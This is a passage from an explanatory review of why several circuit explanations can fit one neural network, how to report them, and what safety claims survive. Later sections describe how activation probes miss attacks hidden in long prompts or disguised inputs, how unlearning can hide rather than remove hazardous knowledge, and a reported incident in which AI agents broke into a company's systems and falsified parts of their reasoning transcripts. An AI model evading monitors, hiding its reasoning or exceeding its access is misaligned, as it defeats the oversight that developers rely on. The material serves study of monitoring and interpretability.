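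The analogy works better for differences that researchers already treat as harmless, such as rotated axes or rescaled weights. A rotation has an exact inverse, and both sets of coordinates describe the same activations.

One response to the puzzle about mechanics does apply to circuits, which is to emphasise the structure that the formulations share. French (2011) defends this approach in *Metaphysical underdetermination*. Joshi and colleagues take a similar view of hidden variables, drawing on the structuralist tradition in philosophy, which holds that science gives us knowledge of relations rather than of things in themselves. In the hand-worked XOR network, all nine perfect circuits contain the neuron h2 and all its connections. A researcher can therefore be confident that h2 cancels the other signals when both inputs are active, without deciding which of the nine circuits is correct.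 But the shared part may be too small to explain much, as it may be for the 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2.

### Can different purposes reconcile the rivals?

Pluralism explains why an account in terms of attention heads doesn't conflict with one in terms of individual connections. But it doesn't resolve the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found in small networks, because they deliberately held both the purpose and the way of simplifying constant. Each of the 85 perfect circuits in their XOR network can reproduce the network's behaviour alone, and all are described at the same level of detail. A pluralist therefore can't reconcile them by saying that one is for prediction and another is for control.

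A better reply is that the rival explanations may each correctly describe part of a redundant system. In the OR network, {A} and {B} conflict only if their proponents also claim that nothing else produces the output. Otherwise, each explanation correctly identifies a sufficient node, and the complete account is that the network has two routes to the output. A realist can accept this too, because an algorithm can include a redundant step.

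This reply works for only some of the rival explanations of the hand-worked XOR network. It works for the circuit that uses h1 and h2 and the one that uses h2 and h3, because h1 and h3 both count the active inputs and both contribute to the intact network's output. It doesn't work for the circuit with cut connections, in which h1 passes on only the first input and h3 only the second. Neither neuron does that in the intact network, so this circuit describes an altered version of the network.

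Redundancy also doesn't help when two explanations assign different functions to the same part, as with the readings of h3 as OR and as AND. The swaps ruled out the AND reading, which can't be describing a spare pathway because there is only one h3.

To claim that two circuits each partly explain a network's behavior, researchers have to show that both contribute to the answer when the whole network is running. Chen and colleagues haven't shown this for their low-overlap circuits in GPT-2.

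### Is it enough that an explanation works?

The main difficulty for pragmatists is that two explanations can work equally well on every input tested so far and then diverge on a new one. Suppose a researcher studies only sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The model might be outputting the first name, or it might be outputting the name that isn't repeated. Both explanations predict "Mary". If we swap the two names throughout the sentence, both predict "John", so they are equally useful for controlling the output in this way. But if the sentence begins "John and Mary" and John still gives the drink, the first-name explanation predicts "John" and the other predicts "Mary".

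Critics objected to van Fraassen on similar grounds. Our best theories could have rivals that fit all the evidence to date but predict different future observations, so even believing that a theory will keep predicting correctly goes beyond the evidence. Van Fraassen replied that we must take at least this risk to use a theory at all, and that believing the theory to be true is a larger risk. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help the researcher decide which explanation of the "Mary and John" task to rely on.

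Joshi and colleagues argue, against Nanda and colleagues, that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. This is a requirement of identifiability, but it has a practical motive. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data.

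Nanda and colleagues discuss the same failure of those classifiers. They had predicted that the classifiers would generalise better than ordinary ones, and this was mostly false. They count this in favour of proxy tasks, because years of measuring how accurately autoencoders rebuild activations might not have revealed the failure. They also warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and they recommend testing on different data. So the two sides agree on much of the remedy. Joshi and colleagues add that theory can show in advance which assumption to check, whereas someone who relies on proxies may discover the problem only when a method fails.

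In the Sonnet 4.5 example, a pragmatist needs to rule out one alternative explanation but doesn't need to know which attention heads recognise a test. Subtracting the vector might have revealed behaviour that the model had been suppressing during tests, or it might have caused some of the misbehaviour itself. The 8% figure supports a conclusion about the unsteered model only if researchers can rule out the second possibility. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty is verifying that a result like this isn't a side effect.

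A pragmatist can therefore tolerate rival explanations as long as they give the same answer to every question people will use them to answer. The circuit of h1 and h2 gives the same output as the circuit of h2 and h3 on every input, so either is good enough for predicting the output. But they give different predictions about removing h1. The first circuit implies that the network will stop computing XOR, but it won't, because h3 takes over. Picking one of the two circuits at random is therefore not good enough for someone who wants to disable the behaviour.

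Méloux and colleagues suggest that stating the goal also resolves the dispute over dormant pathways. Wu, Geiger and colleagues wanted explanations that predict and manipulate behaviour, while Makelov and colleagues wanted to avoid misrepresenting the model's mechanism. This explains why the two groups judged the same method differently. But the disputed direction in GPT-2 still isn't useful, because swaps along it rarely changed the model's answer.

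### What remains objective

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines parts of all three positions. It agrees with pluralists that a network has no single correct explanation independent of anyone's purpose. But once researchers have chosen the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, their preferences don't affect which explanation has the lowest error.

An explanation can be objective without being unique. The OR network produces a three-way tie on the ordinary faithfulness test and a win for {A, B} when the questions include interventions, and both results are equally facts about the network. The paper's argument is therefore compatible with realism, though a realist who wants to find the true algorithm still needs an identifiable task. According to the paper, pragmatists also need a comparison, such as a network with random weights, because without one a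 benchmark of usefulness can reward an explanation that doesn't reflect the network's computation.

A sceptic could object that this only moves the arbitrariness into the choice of task, since a researcher could allow just a few candidates to ensure that their preferred explanation wins. The paper concedes that its framework doesn't prevent this, and recommends that researchers declare the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Some choices are easier to defend. For example, someone who plans to edit a model has a good reason to include questions about interventions, whatever explanation they hope to find.

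Williams and colleagues argue that philosophers can help with choices like these. If the field makes its assumptions explicit, it can separate real obstacles from problems that exist only because researchers expected a single decomposition. Their argument for pluralism mostly concerns explanations at different levels and for different purposes, so it doesn't resolve the problem of rival explanations at the same level.

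They also recommend distinguishing a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state that carries information, from its *content*, what the information is about. Researchers use the word "feature" for both. If two autoencoders find different directions that both respond to legal language, the results differ in vehicle. When one researcher labels a direction "legal language" and another labels the same direction "formal writing", they disagree about its content. Retraining the autoencoder might help with the difference in vehicle, but to settle the disagreement about content, the researchers need to test the direction on formal texts unrelated to law.

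Williams and colleagues think that the field also undervalues behaviour as evidence about mechanisms. An algorithm can fail in characteristic ways, as the pizza algorithm does with opposite numbers, so careful studies of unusual inputs can show which algorithm a network uses before anyone examines its neurons.

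## How should several valid explanations be reported?

Most papers report one circuit, even when other circuits would have passed the same tests. For the OR network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating that "either pathway suffices; both are consistent with the data", which reports the equivalence class instead of one member. Such a statement is easy to write for a network with two internal nodes. For the trained XOR network, Méloux and colleagues could list all 85 perfect circuits only because they had tried every candidate.

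### Reporting a set of circuits

A researcher with limited data can report a *confidence set*, which contains every candidate whose error could plausibly be the lowest. Suppose three circuits disagree with the full model on 4, 6 and 40 of 200 prompts. The difference between 4 and 6 could easily be chance, so the set includes the first two circuits and excludes the third. Testing more prompts might show which of the first two has the lower error, unless their true errors are equal.

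Nobody can test every candidate in a language model, so Méloux and colleagues recommend a substitute called bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new set of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats.
2. Rerun the whole circuit search on it.
3. Do this at least 100 times, and report how much the circuits overlap and how much their errors vary.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 80%. Their own bootstrapped circuits averaged 56%. The compute needed depends on the search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits with ACDC, or roughly ten GPU-hours each, so 100 reruns would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

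A high overlap shows that a search is repeatable, but not that its answer is unique. If ACDC always visits the OR network's nodes in the same order, it will return the same node every time and miss the other.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeatability into a guarantee. They run a search on many random subsets of the data and count how often it selects each component. A component is "in" if the share of runs that select it exceeds a threshold τ, and "out" if the share that reject it does. Otherwise the method abstains. With high statistical confidence, the "in" and "out" decisions would survive any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

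*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log(probability of deleting each example), rounded down.

If each run deletes 90% of the examples and τ is 0.95, *r* is 5. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with the same or better accuracy. The guarantee covers changes to the data, but it doesn't rule out rival explanations. If a search always found {A} in the OR network, the method would certify that A is in the circuit and B is not. If small differences in the data determined which node the search found, each node would get about half the votes, and the method would abstain on both.

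### Assigning probabilities to the candidates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes a Bayesian report. The researcher gives each explanation a prior probability and updates it with the results:

new probability of *e* ∝ prior probability of *e* × probability of the results if *e* is correct.

Three proposals for how a model answers "Mary" when John gives the drink could each allow a 10% chance that the model outputs "John", even though it answers "Mary" every time.

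| Proposal | Prior | After ten sentences that open "Mary and John" | After one more that opens "John and Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the first name | 50% | 62.5% | 16% |
| Output the name that isn't repeated | 30% | 37.5% | 84% |
| Output the second name | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The first ten sentences eliminate the third proposal but don't distinguish between the other two, whose odds stay at 5 to 3. The first proposal's lead comes entirely from the prior, so a reader who saw only its 62.5% probability would mistake an assumption for a finding. The report should include the prior and state that the evidence favours neither of the remaining proposals. The last sentence does distinguish between them, and a researcher can use the probabilities to look for other tests that would.

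For real circuits, the prior has to cover far more candidates than anyone can list, and the researcher must choose an error model, such as the 10% here. The probabilities also add up to 100% even if every candidate is poor, so reporting the lowest error alongside them helps readers see whether even the best candidate fits poorly.

### Keeping the connections that most runs choose

A simpler option is to repeat the search and publish a consensus. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that most runs select. In their copying task, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Keeping only the connections common to all five word-frequency conditions was much too strict, and the resulting circuits retained between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy.

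*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) instead scores each connection by the share of analysis settings in which it survives. Connections that survive in every setting are "core", those in at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". The method estimates the effects of all connections once and then applies different cut-offs to them, which adds only 5.5% to the running time. The cut-offs need to be chosen carefully, because if each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the core is just the strictest setting's circuit. This happened on all 50 prompts in one of Parekh's tests, but on only 8 of 50 with nine settings that didn't nest in this way.

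Parekh replaced the core components' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output nearly three times as far towards that answer as replacing the same number of random components, so the core contains components that affect the output. But the scores describe only the chosen cut-offs, and any error in the original estimates affects every setting.

Consensus methods fail when a network has separate pathways that can each do the task. If there are three and each run finds one at random, each of their connections will appear in about a third of the runs, and the method will treat all three pathways as noise. Something similar could happen in GPT-2, where Chen and colleagues found pairs of accurate circuits with very few connections in common.

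The nine perfect circuits in the hand-worked XOR network share only h2 and its connections, and a consensus circuit built from only these parts computes the wrong function, because it always outputs 0. Every other connection appears in at least six of the nine circuits, so a majority vote keeps the whole network and simplifies nothing. Researchers should therefore test the consensus circuit itself and record which connections tend to replace each other. In the OR network, A and B would never appear in the same smallest circuit, which would suggest that they are alternatives.

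### Running every defensible analysis

The *multiverse method*, which Mahale borrowed from psychology, varies the researcher's choices as well as the data. The researcher lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs all the combinations, and reports how often each conclusion appears. Mahale requires a citation for each setting and a fixed program that turns circuits into claims, so that nobody can adjust the wording after seeing the results.

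Mahale's filing rule, intended for claims that companies submit to regulators, accepts the most common claim only if

share of settings that produce the claim ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the tolerated share of disagreement. At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the claim must appear in at least 95%, 90% or 80% of settings. The most common claim about GPT-2's "Mary and John" circuit appeared in 41%, or 3,107 of 7,561, so it fails at all three. It would pass only if the rule tolerated 59% disagreement. Even the vaguest version of the claim, which had just two possible values, reached only 73%.

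The 41% excludes 8,279 combinations that produced no acceptable circuit. Counting them as failures to support the claim would lower the share to about 20%. Mahale therefore requires researchers to report how many combinations they discarded. The share also depends on the list of settings, since adding several near-copies of a favourable setting would raise it.

A more serious weakness is that different settings can produce the same claim even when it reveals nothing about the model. Mahale also ran the claim program on random sets of connections. Sets with 1,000 or more connections included every component, so they always produced the same claim, which would pass the filing rule with a share of 100%. The rule should require a comparison with random circuits of the same size. Mahale reports this comparison but doesn't make it a condition for filing.

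### Comparing with random networks

Another check is to run the same analysis on networks that have not learned the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that keeps the network's architecture and randomises its weights. The researcher repeats the full analysis on *B* random networks and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

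If a mask search finds a 99% accurate circuit in GPT-2 and an equally accurate one in exactly one of 20 randomised copies, *p* is 2/21 (about 0.095). This is weak evidence that the circuit reflects anything GPT-2 learned. With 20 copies, *p* cannot be lower than 1/21 (about 0.048).

The paper applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Using any layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But their performance on each layer was statistically indistinguishable from their performance on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. Some of the information a probe uses is already present in the representations of individual words and survives random processing. For parts of speech, probes did better on BERT than on the randomised copies only in the middle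 layers.

The choice of random network determines what the test rules out. To test whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, the paper randomised the later layers but kept the original word representations. The final trained layers still did better than the randomised ones, so the model had added geographical information that wasn't in the words alone. The main drawback is having to repeat the analysis, although researchers can use less demanding comparisons, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations.

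This test catches false discoveries by showing how well the method scores when there is nothing to find, but it can't be used to choose between two real explanations. In the OR network, {A} and {B} get the same *p*-value because they have the same faithfulness and are tested against the same random comparisons.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want papers to say what would have to be true for the evidence to support one causal explanation. They ask authors to:

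1. State in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each main assumption, or say what result would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

For the "Mary and John" circuit, Lin and Liu would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway for the task, the interventions don't activate parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. GPT-2's backup heads make the second assumption doubtful. Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with this concern. That is unfair, because the original paper reported the backup heads and discussed a model with two identical circuits.

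Lin and Liu's audit of thirty papers is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and so couldn't have seen an assumptions section in the main text. Between 19 and 26 of the thirty papers treated a score such as faithfulness as sufficient support for a causal claim, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders. The smaller audit, of ten papers, did search the main texts. Disclosing assumptions takes little effort and helps readers see which rival explanations a study hasn't excluded, but it doesn't exclude any of them. Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure could become boilerplate.

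In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose keeping such a record up to date after publication. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on a shared platform, turn good practice into guidelines, and link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Their opening example is the dispute over networks that combine card shuffles. The coset explanation would have been linked to the sign-reversal experiments, so readers could have seen which part of the argument weakened when a later team found the same results in networks that can't use cosets.

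This depends on people contributing and maintaining the links. Lan and colleagues say nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested it in practice, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is right.

### When the set is too large to list

A short rule can sometimes describe a large set of circuits exactly. For the hand-worked XOR network, the rule "keep all of h2, and give each input a route through h1 or h3" covers all nine circuits. It also specifies which combinations of connections work, unlike a table of how often each connection appears.

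The report should also say where the members' predictions differ.

| Intervention | Prediction of the nine circuits | Result in the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove h2 | All nine predict OR | OR |
| Remove h1 | Four predict XOR, five predict another function | XOR |
| Remove h1 and h3 | All nine predict an output of 0 | Always 0 |

Anyone who needs to know about h2 can use any of the circuits, because they agree about it. They differ on what happens when h1 is removed, so someone who plans to remove it has to run that experiment on the full network. Even circuits that agree could all be wrong about an intervention that nobody has tried.

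In a language model, researchers have to work from a sample of circuits. If 20 circuits drawn uniformly at random from the whole set all make the same prediction, up to about 14% of the set could still make a different one, at 95% confidence. With 100 circuits, the limit is about 3%. But search methods don't sample uniformly, because they favour circuits that are easy to find. Chen and colleagues found pairs of accurate circuits whose connections were distributed very differently across the layers, so even a broad statement about which layers matter may be false for some circuits in the set.

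A better approach is to search deliberately for circuits that disagree. Chen and colleagues' search penalises circuits for reusing connections, but a researcher could adapt it to penalise them for making the same prediction about a planned intervention. An accurate circuit with a different prediction would show that the faithfulness test hasn't settled what the intervention would do. Failing to find one would be stronger evidence of agreement than another 20 ordinary searches, although the search might have missed it.

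## Which safety claims survive when several explanations fit?

If two accurate circuits predict different results for the same intervention, a safety claim based on one of them may be false. But many safety claims don't depend on which circuit is right. The table sorts safety claims by what would make them true. In the table, C is a component or circuit and B is a behaviour.

| Claim | What would make it true | Effect of a second valid explanation |
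|---|---|---|
| Changing C changes B | An experiment in which it does | None |
| C is the mechanism of B | C produces B, and nothing else does | The claim fails |
| Removing C removes B | Without C, the network never shows B | The claim fails if the other pathway works without C |
| The network has no mechanism for B | Every candidate fails | Even one valid explanation refutes the claim |
| A monitor catches 95% of cases of B | A count of hits and misses | None, as long as the inputs stay similar |

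If adding a vector makes a model more polite, that remains true even if many other vectors would do the same, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue. The claim covers only the prompts and vector sizes tested.

Calling something "the mechanism" implies that it is the only one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supports. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

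### Removing one pathway of three

Suppose a model can answer a certain kind of hazardous question through any of three pathways, P, Q and R. P and Q respond to plain questions, and R responds only when the question appears inside a long document.

| Pathways removed | Plain questions | Questions inside long documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | Answers |
| P | Answers, through Q | Answers, through R |
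| P and Q | Fails | Answers, through R |
| P, Q and R | Fails | Fails |

Suppose a team searches for a circuit using plain questions and finds P, which is perfectly faithful on its own. Judging by faithfulness alone, the team would expect removing P to remove the capability. But when the team tests the full model without P, the capability remains because another circuit, Q, still works. This test is necessary even if Q looked inactive beforehand, since a backup circuit may respond only after P is removed.

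The team then finds and removes Q, and the model fails every plain question. R is still intact, although the capability seems to be gone. More plain questions wouldn't reveal R, and neither would another circuit search on them, because R contributes nothing to those answers.

To remove the capability, the team needs a blocking set, which is a set of components whose removal breaks every circuit. If each of the three pathways is a chain of two components, there are three smallest circuits and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smallest blocking sets, each with one component from every chain. The team can remove one of these sets and test the model directly without deciding which circuit is the real one, but the result covers only the kinds of input in the test.

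Attempts to remove knowledge from a model can also leave it there. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. It can still be true that these models score lower on a particular test, but showing that they no longer contain the knowledge requires separate evidence.

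### What the evidence about refusal supports

Joshi and colleagues use refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, to show how the evidence limits what researchers can claim. They distinguish three kinds of evidence, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Suppose an activation is high on 95 of 100 prompts that the model refuses and on 5 of 100 that it answers. A researcher can predict refusal from the activation, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses the activation to refuse. An earlier layer might detect that a prompt is about weapons, then raise this activation and trigger the refusal through a separate route.

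If researchers intervene by setting an activation themselves and the model refuses more often, they know that changing it affects refusal under the tested conditions. They still don't know whether the model has other mechanisms for refusal, or whether the result would hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards).

*Counterfactuals.* For a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, researchers can also ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires an account of how the model's parts interact.

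A counterfactual claim must also state what stays fixed. Suppose component A makes the model refuse, and B is an idle backup. If we remove A and let B respond, the model still refuses, which suggests that it didn't refuse because of A. If we remove A but also keep B idle, the model doesn't refuse, which suggests that it did. Anyone with the weights can run both experiments, but the results don't show which one is the right test of the claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that safety checks often involve counterfactual questions like this, such as whether an output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened.

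### Refusal has more than one internal basis

Early work traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews how later research complicated this account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that refusal depends on several independent mechanisms, although the evidence weakened with each additional one. This could mean that a model has only a few such mechanisms or that the later ones are harder to find.

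Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts that models might decline, including harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different sets were related but distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

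An experiment that recorded only whether the model refused would therefore suggest a single mechanism. Other tests showed that the basis of safety refusals didn't fully account for other kinds of refusal, although one component drawn from all the categories had a broad effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core with more specialised parts around it. For such a model, it is safe to claim that this component affects refusal, but not that refusal depends only on it.

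*Minionese* also describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. Multiple mechanisms make a dangerous capability harder to remove, but they can also help defenders, because a monitor that reads the harmfulness representation might still work when refusal has failed.

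### Claims that a mechanism is absent

Researchers could prove that a model has a mechanism for deception by finding one, but to prove that it has none, they would have to rule out every candidate. The blog post *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

How little depends on how often the search finds mechanisms that do exist. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a model has a deceptive mechanism, and the search never raises a false alarm. If it detects 90% of such mechanisms, finding nothing lowers the chance to

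(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If it detects only 30%, the chance falls only to about 15%.

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by training models to misbehave in known ways and checking whether an auditor finds the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap report that examining individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. But a deliberately trained behaviour may be easier to find than one that developed by itself, so these tests may overstate the detection rate.

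Researchers can make narrower claims that a mechanism is absent. An exhaustive search by He and colleagues could rule out all but one pair of attention heads in each of five small models, but it covered only pairs of whole heads, one task and one position in the sentence. A deceptive mechanism could involve any number of parts and might operate only in situations that the researchers hadn't thought to test.

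### Monitors that read activations

A monitor can be useful even if nobody knows the true mechanism. For example, a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Researchers can run it on labelled prompts and count how many cyberattack requests it misses and how many harmless requests it flags. Two probes that rely on different features can both be good monitors.

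Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Good results on short prompts didn't guarantee good results on long ones. The simplest probe scores each word and averages the scores, so the harmless words in a long input can outweigh an attack. Suppose an attack is ten consecutive words that score 5 each, and every harmless word scores −1. With ten harmless words, the average is 2. With 990, it is −0.94, so a probe that flags averages above zero misses the attack. A probe that instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive words gets 5 in both cases.

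The "rolling" probe in the table works on this principle, but gives some words more weight than others. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, designed another probe. The standard attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole input. None of the three probes had been trained on long prompts.

| Share of attacks missed | Standard attention probe | Rolling probe | AlphaEvolve probe |
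|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Long prompts | 88% | 3% | 5% |
| Conversations over several turns | 36% | 26% | 32% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| Automatically disguised attacks | 43% | 42% | 28% |

The three probes perform almost identically on short prompts, so testing on those prompts doesn't reveal the failure on long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced the misses on them to about 1%, but required 22 times the training resources.

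The rolling and AlphaEvolve probes are also statistically indistinguishable in overall error, but one misses far more known jailbreaks and the other far more disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and chose the version with the lowest error on a validation set, but another version of the same design often did much better on the final tests. Like circuits, several monitors can therefore fit the available data about equally well and then behave differently on new inputs.

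Developers can expose the problem in monitors by collecting new labelled examples, without finding the true mechanism. They can also combine detectors. When Kramár and colleagues used a language model for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though with wide uncertainty. Their improvements did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

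Judging monitors by their error rates works best when experts can label the examples. Experts can usually agree on whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Confirmed cases of a model secretly deceiving its developers are much rarer, so a deception monitor's error rate is harder to measure. Researchers may have to use staged cases, which could differ from real ones as much as the long prompts differed from the short ones.

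### Agreement as evidence

Rival explanations can also support a safety claim when they all make the same prediction. Two proposed circuits might use different heads to detect a harmful request, but both predict that strengthening a later signal will make the model refuse. That prediction is correct if at least one of the circuits correctly describes the signal's effect.

Different methods can support a conclusion in a similar way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested, although it didn't say so.

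Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true, because training doesn't directly reward the two copies for truthful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. If two methods each mislead researchers 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be misleading only 1% of the time. If the same feature of the activations misleads both, they could be misleading together close to 10% of the time. Varying the prompts doesn't involve reading activations, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

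### How laboratories use interpretability now

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on explaining neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced a shift towards safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

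One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers understand their limits poorly, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

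The team also investigates incidents in which Claude has behaved badly, including attacks on real computer systems, to learn what the model was "thinking" or which part of its situation led it to act. An investigator can show that a detail made a difference by rerunning the model with only that detail changed, even if other details would have made a difference too. The investigator would need more evidence to call that detail *the* cause.

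Monitoring and incident investigation do not require a unique explanation of the whole network. Neither can show that a model has no dangerous mechanism, though a complete explanation might. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

Some investigations do not examine a model's activations. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of interpretability in the reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR. METR relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations could have provided separate evidence, but METR could not query the main model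 involved.

### Explanations for regulators

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Mahale identifies three provisions of the Act, as amended in 2026, that a circuit-level explanation might help providers meet.

- **Annex IV, point 2(b),** requires a description of the general logic behind the system and its algorithms. A circuit could show how a trained model processes some of its inputs, but one circuit explains one behaviour and not the logic of the whole system.
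- **Annex IV, point 2(e),** asks for an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. A tool that reads activations could be one of those measures, and its error rates would be relevant to the assessment.
- **Article 86(1)** gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

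Rival explanations are a particular problem under Article 86, because it concerns a decision about one person. Suppose a system rejects a loan application. One account of the model attributes the decision to income and another to postcode, and both fit past decisions because income and postcode usually vary together. The applicant needs to know which one mattered in this case. Rerunning the system with a different postcode and the same income would help to show this without identifying a circuit.

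Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. In the GPT-2 study, the two most common claims were that a behaviour came mainly from early layers and that the same behaviour came mainly from late layers. If both claims were acceptable, a provider could run both analyses and file the one that looked better. A regulator who got the other result couldn't tell whether the provider had made a mistake, and a person challenging a decision would have no settled explanation to dispute.

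Mahale's filing rule would reject both claims because neither appears in enough of the reasonable analyses. But the study covers one small model and one task, so it doesn't show that circuit evidence would fail for an actual high-risk system. Two auditors could also agree and both be wrong because they used the same default settings.

Providers could avoid part of this problem by filing the results of interventions instead of claiming to have found the mechanism. They would state which component they changed, what they replaced its activations with, which inputs they used and how often the output changed. A second auditor could repeat the experiment on the full model. Two auditors who had found different circuits could still confirm each other's results, because both results could be true.
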